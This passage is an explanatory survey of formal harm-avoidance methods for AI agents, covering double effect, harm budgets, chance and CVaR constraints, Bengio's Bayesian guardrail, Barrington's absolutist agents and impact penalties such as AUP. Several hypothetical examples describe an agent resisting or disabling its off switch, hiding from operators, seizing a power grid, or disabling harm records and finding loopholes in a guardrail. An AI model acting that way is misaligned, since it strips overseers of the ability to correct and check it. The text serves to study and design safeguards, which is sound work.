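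To check the fourth condition, the program deletes everything about the victim from its description of the situation and works out whether the good effect still follows. Switching the trolley still saves the two people when the person on the side track is deleted, so the death is a side effect. Pushing someone stops the trolley only if that person is there, so the death is a means and the program refuses to push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this test "far from perfect", partly because it becomes less intuitive when the same object appears in both effects. Their program also can't handle uncertainty.

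### Judging whole plans

A planner has to judge sequences of actions, but most ethical principles deal with one action at a time. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows how to extend such principles to plans. Two of them deal directly with harm. As Lindner and colleagues put them in a 2018 talk with the same title, the do-no-harm principle rules out anything that leads to negative consequences, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle makes an exception for unintended side effects.

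Some principles take much more computation to check than others. A planner can check a plan for forbidden actions by reading through it once. But it has to compare a plan with every alternative to confirm that the plan has the highest total utility, and there may be astronomically many alternatives.

Checking whether a plan is responsible for a harm can also be slow. A planner could delete actions from the plan and simulate the rest to see whether the harm disappears, but deleting one action at a time isn't enough. If a plan cuts a hospital's power in two places, deleting either cut alone leaves the hospital without power. The planner has to try combinations, and a plan with 20 actions has more than a million of them.

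Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a quicker test for harm used as a means. A harmful effect counts as a means if one action in the plan requires it and a later action produces the good effect. In the break-in, the agent can't go in until the door is broken, and it picks up the medicine afterwards, so the broken door is a means. But the test doesn't require the action that depends on the harm to help the later one. If the agent went through the broken door to get out of the rain, then collected the medicine somewhere else, the broken door would still count as a means to the medicine.

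### What an agent intends

The third condition of double effect requires a way to tell what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving systems that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, so nobody could tell them apart by this choice alone. But one has learned to like killing dogs and kills it intentionally, so only the other complies with the doctrine.

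*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the other choices an agent would make. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would be no less keen to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that the fire would.

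The definition also covers subgoals. In another example, a robot resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. It wouldn't need to resist if something else guaranteed that it would stay on, so under the definition it intends to stay on. Ward and colleagues refine the definition for agents with several reasons for acting, and base it on what the agent believes. They also give a version based only on behaviour, which they apply to reinforcement learning agents and language models.

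Under this definition, the agent in the break-in intends one of the two harms. It intends the door to be broken, because walking in through an already broken door would be just as good for it. The pharmacist's fright is unintended, since the agent would be no closer to the medicine if the pharmacist were going to be frightened anyway. A double-effect rule would forbid the plan because of the broken door alone, even if the patient will die without the medicine.

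This verdict depends on how the designers model the door. If the blow breaks the lock in their model, and the broken lock lets the door open, then the broken lock is a means. If the blow breaks the lock and opens the door as two separate results, the agent needs only the open door, and the broken lock is a side effect.

The agent's other harmful plans pass the means test more easily. The table assumes that somebody has listed each harm:

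| Plan | Harm | Role in the plan | Do no harm | Do no instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | Broken door | Means | Refuse | Refuse |
| Tamper with orders | Another patient goes without | Side effect | Refuse | Accept |
| Switch off the freezer | Samples thaw | Side effect | Refuse | Accept |

The agent needs the medicine and the electricity, and would get them just as well if the other patient and the samples didn't exist. Many of the harms that instrumental convergence predicts are similar, in that an agent takes resources and is indifferent to whoever depended on them. A means test is better suited to plans that depend on harming a person, such as threatening the pharmacist. For other plans, the agent still has to weigh the harm against the benefit.

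### A test in text games

In 2023 Pan and colleagues tested separate harm scores on a large scale in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, which introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Its 134 text games contain more than half a million scenes, and the player chooses what happens next. Agents earn reward for achievements in the game. Separate labels record how much power they seek, how much they reduce other characters' well-being, and how often they lie, steal, kill or otherwise behave unethically. Language models wrote the labels, and Pan and colleagues found the models more accurate than human annotators.

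"Do the Rewards Justify the Means?" (Pan et al., 2023) reports some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically, and tests two ways of reducing it. One is to add an instruction to behave morally to a language-model agent's prompt. The other is to lower the value that a reinforcement learning agent gives to an action if a language model judges the action harmful, much as λh lowers V. The paper concludes that agents can be both competent and moral, and that designers can improve both at once.

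The penalty in these games depends on the action itself, not on how its outcome compares with what would have happened otherwise. This makes it a factual objective, so the theorem about changed environments applies to it. An agent that learned to avoid harm in the games might do needless harm in a different environment.

### Does the weight only move the problem?

One objection to all these rules is that they shift the difficulty to scoring harms. Neither a stricter proportionality limit nor a larger λ has any effect on a harm scored as 0. The rules gave the results they did in the two trolley problems partly because someone had already scored each death as −1.

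Counterfactual harm partly solves this problem, because it doesn't rely on a list of harmful acts. Suppose the agent considers tampering with the pharmacy's orders to divert another patient's medicine, and its model includes that patient, who also values the medicine at 10. Tampering then does about 10 units of harm to one patient and 10 units of good to the other, so any λ above 0 makes the agent refuse. The designers don't have to foresee the tampering for this to work, as long as they include everyone it might affect in the model.

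The agent still gives no weight to anyone missing from its model. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, by Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), has a similar gap. Their agent has a threshold for each of its values, such as privacy, and accepts a change in the world only if the change scores high enough on all of them. If the agent has no score for how a change affects privacy, the change automatically passes the privacy threshold.

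A large weight also magnifies errors in the harm estimate. With a λ of 100, an error of 0.05 changes a plan's score by 5 points, which could outweigh a real difference in benefit. A large weight makes the optimizer's curse worse too, because underestimates of harm have more effect on which plan looks best.

Designers may be able to check an agent's harm estimates by observing its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, a 2025 paper, proves that an observer can use an AI's behaviour to set bounds on what it believes about the harm its decisions do relative to a default. The proof assumes that the experiments record how well off the affected person is, so this method wouldn't reveal what the agent believes about a harm that nobody measures.

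## Budgets, probability thresholds and absolute prohibitions

A valuable enough goal will outweigh harm no matter how heavily an agent weighs that harm. To rule out some harms regardless of the goal's value, designers need a limit that doesn't rise with that value.

### Budgets for expected harm

One such limit is a budget. In a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the designers cap the expected total cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the agent's problem as

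maximise J(π) subject to μ(π) ≤ ℓ

where π is a policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, μ(π) is its expected total cost and ℓ is the budget.

Suppose the agent can't queue for the medicine, and its designers set a harm budget of 2. Breaking in does harm of 4, so it exceeds the budget whether the medicine is worth 10 or 1,000. The proportionality test ruled out the break-in when the medicine was worth 10 but allowed it at 1,000.

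But the budget limits only the average harm. An agent could toss a coin, break in on heads and stay at home on tails. Its expected harm would then be exactly 2, and it would get the medicine almost half the time. According to Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the best policy in a constrained process may have to randomise, and it may also depend on where the agent is likely to start. An ordinary reward maximiser has one policy that is best from every starting point.

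A budget acts like a weight on harm that rises with the value of the goal. A maximiser would be indifferent between breaking in and staying at home if each point of harm counted as about 2.5 when the medicine is worth 10, and about 248 when it is worth 1,000. With a budget, designers don't have to work out these weights, but they still have to score the harms.

A budget on expected harm also permits small chances of catastrophe. A budget of 1 allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe scored at 1,000, because the expected harm is 1. If scratching a door also scores 1, the agent treats that risk as no worse than a certain scratch. Scoring the catastrophe at a million would cut the permitted chance to one in a million, but no finite score would cut it to zero.

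### Limits on the worst cases

A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may exceed a set level:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

Here C is the total cost of one run and ε is the permitted probability of going over the limit. Researchers also call this a value-at-risk constraint, a term from finance. A stricter version limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction ε of runs.

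The three plans below have the same expected harm. Suppose designers could cap expected harm at 1, cap the chance of harm above 10 at 1%, or cap the average harm in the worst 1% of cases at 10.

| Plan | Expected harm | Chance of harm above 10 | Average harm in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% chance of harm of 20 | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.1% chance of harm of 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 100 |

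All three plans meet the expected-harm budget. The chance constraint rules out the second plan but allows the third. It would still allow the third if the catastrophe were a million times worse, because only the probability of going over the limit matters. Once an agent has done more than 10 points of harm, the chance constraint also gives it no reason to stop, since the run counts as a violation either way. The CVaR limit allows only the first plan. The third could meet it only if the chance of catastrophe fell to one in 10,000.

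Any policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint with the same ℓ and ε. Tangri and Calliess go further and use a test that is stricter than both and needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost:

(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ

With a harm limit of 10 and a permitted violation probability (ε) of 1%, a plan with an average harm of 1 passes if its standard deviation is below about 0.9. The test rejects some plans that meet the chance constraint, but an agent learning by trial and error can estimate the average and standard deviation more reliably than the probability of a violation. If ε is 0.1%, a plan that just meets the chance constraint exceeds the harm limit about once in 1,000 trial runs, so the agent learns very little from counting violations. Tangri and Calliess report that their method was the only one that reliably met the chance constraint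 in all three of their test environments.

An agent may also be unsure about the present, such as whether somebody is asleep behind the pharmacy door. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) points out that averaging over what the agent believes can hide dangerous possibilities. Its planner instead evaluates each action by the worst fraction of the situations the agent might be in.

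### A threshold on the probability of harm

If designers can describe harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, they can limit its probability directly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a "guardrail", a program that rejects any action an agent proposes if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

The true probability depends on how the world works, which is uncertain, so the guardrail considers many theories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as data comes in. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If the guardrail averaged their predictions, the other members could outvote the one who correctly foresees harm. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but it would ignore that some members' theories are far less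 plausible than others.

Suppose the agent wants to tamper with the pharmacy's orders, the harm is that another patient goes without medicine, and the threshold is 5%. The guardrail has four theories about the ordering system:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is about 2.8%, so a guardrail that averages would allow the tampering.

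Bengio and colleagues' first rule multiplies each theory's probability by its estimate of the chance of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here that is theory C, so the guardrail uses 20% and rejects the plan. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the estimate selected by this rule is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories form a countable list, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. It doesn't establish how much data is enough.

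The second rule doesn't assume that an agent's observations are independent, which they rarely are, because they depend on what the agent does. The rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. With an α of 0.1, it keeps only A and B, uses 0.5% as the chance of harm, and allows the tampering. With an α of 0.05, it also keeps C and rejects the tampering.

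If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, this rule guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the guardrail never underestimates the chance of harm from any action. This can require a very small α. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. The guardrail then has to account for very unlikely theories, some of which will predict harm from almost any action.

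Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated machine with ten levers. The agent seeks reward, which depends on the lever it pulls and on hidden settings, but the machine explodes if the reward is too high. In 10,000 games per guardrail setting, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With an α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

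The proofs also assume that the data records harm correctly. While the recording works, the guardrail can't distinguish the theory that predicts harm from one that predicts only *recorded* harm. If the agent disables the recording, the new data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by keeping both theories under consideration. If the correct one counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

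Designers also have to define what counts as harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest stating the safety rules in ordinary language and having the guardrail estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of them. The guardrail would reject the action if that probability is too high. They want a guardrail that only makes predictions and has no goals, so that it has no reason to help the agent it is checking.

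A fixed threshold can also block actions that reduce harm. If a patient has a 50% chance of dying untreated and a 10% chance of dying in surgery, a 5% threshold rules out the surgery. A later version of the guardrail, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), measures how much releasing a prediction would raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it. Such a rule would not count the surgery as raising the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that this version assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where doing nothing is dangerous need separate analysis.

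The later paper also considers whether training could produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It proves that the probability of this is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because hiding a harmful plan takes many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward them. But they concede that nobody can compute either number in practice, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how safe a real system would be.

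### How small risks add up

One guardrail in the lever experiment "cheated" by using the true probability of harm. With a 10% threshold, it still let the agent blow itself up in many games. A game could last 25 moves, and an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of them has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In general, n independent steps that each have a probability q of harm lead to at least one harm with probability

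1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, even though every step meets a 1% threshold. To keep the overall chance at 1%, designers would have to limit each step to about 0.01%.

If the steps aren't independent, the total risk could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if a single hidden flaw ruins either every step or none, and 100% if exactly one step is bound to go wrong. The total risk is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so capping the sum always keeps the total within the cap, but this may be far too strict.

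Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2026 paper, which has one threshold for each release and another for the whole deployment. Both use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large an increase as going from 0.01% to 0.02%. An increase of 0.05 raises a probability of 1% to only 1.05%, but if 100 releases each add 0.05, and the increases simply add up, the probability reaches 60%.

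Meeting the first threshold therefore doesn't ensure that the system meets the second. The paper treats the limit on the whole deployment as an extra condition that designers have to check or assume. It suggests dividing a total risk budget among a limited number of releases, but leaves the details to future work.

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out some of those details for budgets. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit for each action based on the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the agent's circumstances. For example, with 4 points and 8 steps left, the limit might be 0.5. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) applies a chance constraint to the whole sequence of events, which lets the agent's policy depend on what has already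 happened.

Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs doesn't work for rare disasters. If an agent takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster and no disaster follows, nothing is subtracted from its budget, and it can take the same risk again. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead uses "soft budget-tracking", and proves that the expected future cost from any point then stays within the remaining budget.

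Someone also has to decide when the budget resets. If the agent gets a new 1% allowance for each errand and uses all of it, it has a 97% chance of causing at least one harm over a year of daily errands.

### Putting safety first

Designers could instead refuse to trade safety for anything else. A lexicographic order ranks options by their most important feature and considers the next feature only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second.

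Shakerinava and colleagues derive such an order from a condition they call "Safety First". There is one unsafe outcome, and any chance of it, however small, makes an option worse than every option that is certain to be safe. The agent prefers plan A to plan B if

P(safe | A) > P(safe | B), or
P(safe | A) = P(safe | B) and EU(A | safe) > EU(B | safe)

A single utility number cannot represent Safety First preferences. Expected-utility theory requires preferences to have no sudden jumps, so an agent must be willing to take some small enough risk of the worst outcome for a better prize. An agent following Safety First will not take that risk, however small, so it needs two numbers for each plan, one for safety and one for everything else.

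Shakerinava and colleagues compare the lexicographic method with the others using the example of a robot that could take a short cut through a dangerous area. A robot with a finite penalty for risk takes the short cut if it saves enough distance, and so does one with a risk limit above zero. A lexicographic robot goes round, as does one with a risk limit of exactly zero. If every route carried some risk, the lexicographic robot would take the least risky one, but the robot with the zero limit would have no permitted route.

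A lexicographic agent never has to choose its actions at random, whereas an agent with a budget may have to. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a condition similar to ordinary discounting, a lexicographic agent always has a fixed policy that is best from every starting point. Other researchers are developing learning methods for such agents, including *LexiSafe* (2026), which ranks safety above reward.

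In practice, the agent's goal might never influence what it does, because two plans almost never have exactly the same risk. If walking to the pharmacy has a 1.0-in-a-million chance of killing someone and standing still has a 0.9-in-a-million chance, the agent stands still even if a patient needs the medicine to avoid terrible pain. It would spend its time reducing tiny risks instead of running errands. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where designers can't trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

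### Barrington's absolutist agents

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute prohibitions that leave room for ordinary risks. Its main argument is that if an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, it is much more likely to have something wrong with its goals than to have calculated correctly. A ban is therefore likely to improve its behaviour. This resembles the "corrupted hardware" argument for people to follow rules.

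A ban could also restrain an AI whose calculations were right. Barrington imagines beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. An AI that maximised well-being might replace us with them. Teaching it that humans are worth more might not help, since it could discover the claim was false or draw strange conclusions from it. An absolutist AI could believe the replacement would be an improvement and still refuse to carry it out. It could also prefer to stay on but accept a duty not to interfere with its off switch.

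Barrington's agent gives each act a "deontic weight", which measures how far the act upholds or violates the agent's duties. Each killing might have a weight of −1, for example. The agent calculates the expected weight of each act, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and picks the act with the highest rounded weight. It uses expected value only to break ties.

With a unit of 0.1, a 1% chance of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to 0. The agent can take that risk if the benefit is large enough, just as people accept a small risk of killing someone when they drive to the supermarket. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected weight of −10, so the agent won't take that risk if a safer option is available, however large the benefit. Barrington prefers rounding expected weights to rounding small probabilities down to zero, which would ignore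 both risks.

Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. Suppose one act has a 30.1% chance of killing someone and another has a 30% chance, but the first would also cure billions of headaches. Both round to −0.3, so the agent picks the first. An agent that always took the smaller risk would give up the cures to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

The model is less absolute than its name suggests, because below the rounding limit the agent weighs deaths against benefits as any maximiser does. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected weight of −0.001, which rounds to 0, so the agent may take that chance if the benefit is large enough.

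### Any risk, or only large risks?

Philosophers have long argued that absolute prohibitions don't work when outcomes are uncertain. If a ban on killing covers any chance of killing, it forbids almost everything. If it covers only chances above a threshold, an agent can split a forbidden act into smaller acts that are each permitted. With Barrington's unit of 0.1, a 1% chance of killing someone rounds to 0, even though 100 acts that each carry that chance are together expected to kill one person.

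Barrington responds by making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risk, so that after the first few acts a further 1% would no longer round to 0. This blocks the division, but it turns the prohibition into a risk budget, and the designers have to decide how long the budget lasts. If the agent has a lifetime allowance of 0.05 expected deaths, and each ordinary trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the allowance runs out after 50,000 trips. After that, even ordinary errands count against its duties. If the allowance renews every year, 100,000 such agents could use theirs in full and kill an expected 5,000 people a year.

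Neither choice is obviously wrong, since societies also tolerate road deaths but don't allow anyone to cause them deliberately. But to choose, designers must decide how much risk an agent's work is worth, and an absolute prohibition was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

### Can others exploit such an agent?

Barrington's agent violates the sure-thing principle, a standard principle of rational choice. Under this principle, if you should do something when a certain fact is true and also when it is false, you should do it even if you don't know which is the case. Barrington's example is Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If an empty chamber comes up, pulling the trigger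 only frightens her, and nobody else is in danger.

If Ronnie knew the loaded chamber was up, he would have to refuse, because no number of lives saved could justify killing Amber for certain. If he knew an empty one was up, he would have no reason to frighten her. But he doesn't know, so the chance of killing her is 1%, which rounds to 0. The lives at stake then break the tie, so he should pull the trigger.

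Critics argue that others can exploit an agent with such preferences through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Barrington replies that these arguments judge the agent only by outcomes. An absolutist also cares about its duties, so refusing to violate one isn't a loss by its own standards, even if the outcome is worse.

This reply defends refusing to kill, but Ronnie's preferences have a further problem. Suppose 1,000 people will die if he doesn't fire when the loaded chamber is up. If he looks into the revolver first, he will never fire, and an average of 10 people will die. If he doesn't look, he will fire, and the average falls to 0.01. Looking doesn't violate his duty, so by his own ranking he should avoid finding out whether the loaded chamber is up. An AI with the same preferences could have a reason not to investigate whether its plan will kill someone.

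Barrington also considers whether training would gradually remove the prohibitions. An agent rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to break its duties whenever doing so increased its reward. He suggests basing the reward on risk as well. For example, if a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the designers would penalise the agent for prescribing it even when the patient survives. Another option is to train two modules, one that proposes actions to maximise reward and one that vetoes unacceptable risks. The first module would learn that proposing forbidden acts earns it no reward.

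It might also learn which forbidden acts the second module fails to recognise. Barrington accepts that designers must word the duties carefully, since an AI forbidden only to kill might make people miserable enough to kill themselves. Bengio and colleagues list a similar open problem in the 2024 paper, that an agent could learn to find loopholes in their guardrail's risk estimate.

For some prohibitions, no veto module can be perfect even if the wording is exact. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for each output, whether it breaks the rule. A ban on writing computer programs that run forever fails this condition because no algorithm can identify all such programs. A guard that blocks everything forbidden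 by such a rule must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a real guard would make mistakes, and many useful rules meet the condition.

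## Impact penalties: how they are computed and tested

An impact penalty doesn't require a list of harms or acts, unlike a harm budget, which covers only the harms that somebody has scored, or a prohibition, which covers only the acts that somebody has described. The designers choose a baseline, measure how far the agent's actions move the world away from it, and deduct that amount from the agent's reward, whether the changes are good or bad. Fetching a medicine takes only small changes, so a plan that changes much more than the errand needs should lose more reward to the penalty than it gains.

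Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the agent's utility as

U = u − μ × I

where u is the value of its goal, I is its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They want u to have an upper limit that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, and I to have no limit. Otherwise, a valuable enough goal could pay for any amount of impact.

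Their baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To give the AI a definite event to reason about, they suggest sending the switch-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future it expects if the signal got through with the one it expects if the signal was blocked.

Every action moves some atoms, and the effects spread indefinitely, so the designers need a coarser description of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Impact is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts:

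I = max |P(w | on) − P(w | off)|

where w runs over the combinations. If the only fact were whether share prices in Shanghai rose, and the AI raised the probability from 50% to 58%, its impact would be 0.08.

The measure can include facts that nobody cares about, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. The hope is that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing many of these facts at once. Chance effects add little to the measured impact, because the measure uses probabilities that the AI estimates in advance. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who changes sides because of the apricots and decides a close election. The AI could not have predicted this, so its measured impact is low.

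The choice of facts still matters. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an AI that measures impact by the movement of large objects and works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would count as a trivial change compared with that shift. Designers therefore need some idea of which changes matter to people, even if they don't have to list the bad ones.

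A low-impact AI may also be useless, since people build AI systems to change something. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest ways around this. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, for example, one AI could calculate the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each acts as if the other were switched off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own answer to have little effect. The two answers together aim the laser correctly. This works only if neither AI can observe that the other is running.

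### Relative reachability

For a learning agent, designers need a measure that it can calculate at every step. One option is to ask how easily the agent could return to the baseline. The reachability of a state x from a state s is

reach(s, x) = expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to x by the best route, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

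The simplest penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would get no additional penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, fix this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach. If s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is

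d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where x runs over all the possible states and |S| is the number of them. At each step, the agent earns its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else can change, so there are four possible states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four by breaking either vase, both or neither. Once it has broken one, it can reach only two states, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, if γ is 1. If it breaks both, it can reach only the state it is in, and the penalty rises to 0.75. The simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases.

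In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a reason for measuring harm by lost options. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, if the agent breaks a vase, it can't put flowers in it afterwards. They reward the agent for how well it could do a randomly chosen future task, as long as the task would also have been possible by default. When the outcome of every action is certain, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

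### Attainable utility preservation

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best to pursue that goal. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The calculation has three parts:

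penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here r is the task reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the laboratory agent could run its calculation on its own share of the electricity, switch off the freezer next door, or seize the power grid. Its designers have given it three auxiliary goals, and running the calculation on its own share affects none of them.

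| Auxiliary goal | Attainable if it does nothing | After switching off the freezer | After seizing the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a sample frozen | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Light the building | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Run a simulation | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Total change, ignoring signs | 0 | 7 | 9 |

The scale is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20, so the penalty before weighting is 7/20 = 0.35 for the freezer plan and 9/20 = 0.45 for the grid plan. The chance of finishing the calculation is 0.90 for the plan that leaves both alone, 0.91 for the freezer plan and 1 for the grid plan. If λ is 0.3, the plans score 0.90, 0.805 and 0.865 in that order, and the agent leaves both alone. If λ is 0.1, they score 0.90, 0.875 and 0.955, and the agent leaves the freezer alone but takes over the grid.

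Each difference in the penalty is an action's instrumental value for one auxiliary goal. These differences give the worth test something to measure, which it lacked when steps got all their worth from the task. Seizing the grid adds 9 points to what the agent could achieve on goals it isn't pursuing, so the agent gains far more power than it needs for a calculation.

Unlike the worth test, AUP counts losses as well as gains. Switching off the freezer, which passed the worth test, receives a penalty of 0.35 here, mostly because the agent can no longer keep a sample frozen. But AUP also penalizes harmless gains, such as learning to use new software.

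Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because they want people to be able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent expects its operators to shut it down unless it hides. Hiding lets it achieve more on every auxiliary goal than it could after a shutdown, so hiding would incur a large penalty if absolute changes were counted, but none if only losses were. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the AUP formula and adds that using absolute changes helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. However, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) point out that penalising every change can make it harder for the agent to bring about the changes people want.

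The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random because they expected that if an action makes many goals harder to achieve, it will probably make the designers' real goal harder to achieve too. For example, breaking factory equipment makes it harder to manufacture almost any product.

### Which world to compare with

Both measures need a baseline, and researchers have mainly used three. With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the world with how it was when the agent began. This penalises changes the agent did not cause, even the movement of a clock's hands. It also gives the agent a reason to prevent such changes, and researchers call this prevention interference. For instance, if a person is about to eat some food, the agent can keep the world closer to its starting state by taking the food away.

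Krakovna and colleagues (2020) test whether the side-effect term gives an agent an incentive to interfere. They remove the reward for the task, so that only the side-effect term is left. The agent has such an incentive if it could then do better than by following the default course of action, such as doing nothing.

The second baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Clocks move and people eat in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop them. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, a behavior researchers call offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for saving it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized at every later step while the vase is intact. After collecting the reward, it can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. An agent that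 had saved a patient's life would have a similar incentive to let the patient die afterwards.

Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, inaction from the present step. At each step, the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, given everything that has already happened. It receives only one penalty for saving the vase, because the saved vase is part of the baseline from the next step on. Putting the vase back would then be a new change with its own penalty.

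This baseline needs an extra calculation for delayed effects. Suppose the operators will shut the agent down after two steps unless it disables its off switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step gives an attainable reward of 250. Doing nothing at that step still gives 249, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal could disable the switch at the second step instead. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. To correct this, the agent has to simulate doing nothing for several more steps after each option and then compare the attainable rewards. The agent is still running only if it disabled the switch at the first step, so the difference is about 250.

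Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Naiff and Goel note that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Using another door example, Krakovna and colleagues found that the present-step baseline can miss the delayed harm from leaving a door open, and their 2020 paper recommends running the default from the start instead. Other researchers still prefer the present-step baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses it because each action then counts only once and doing nothing incurs no penalty.

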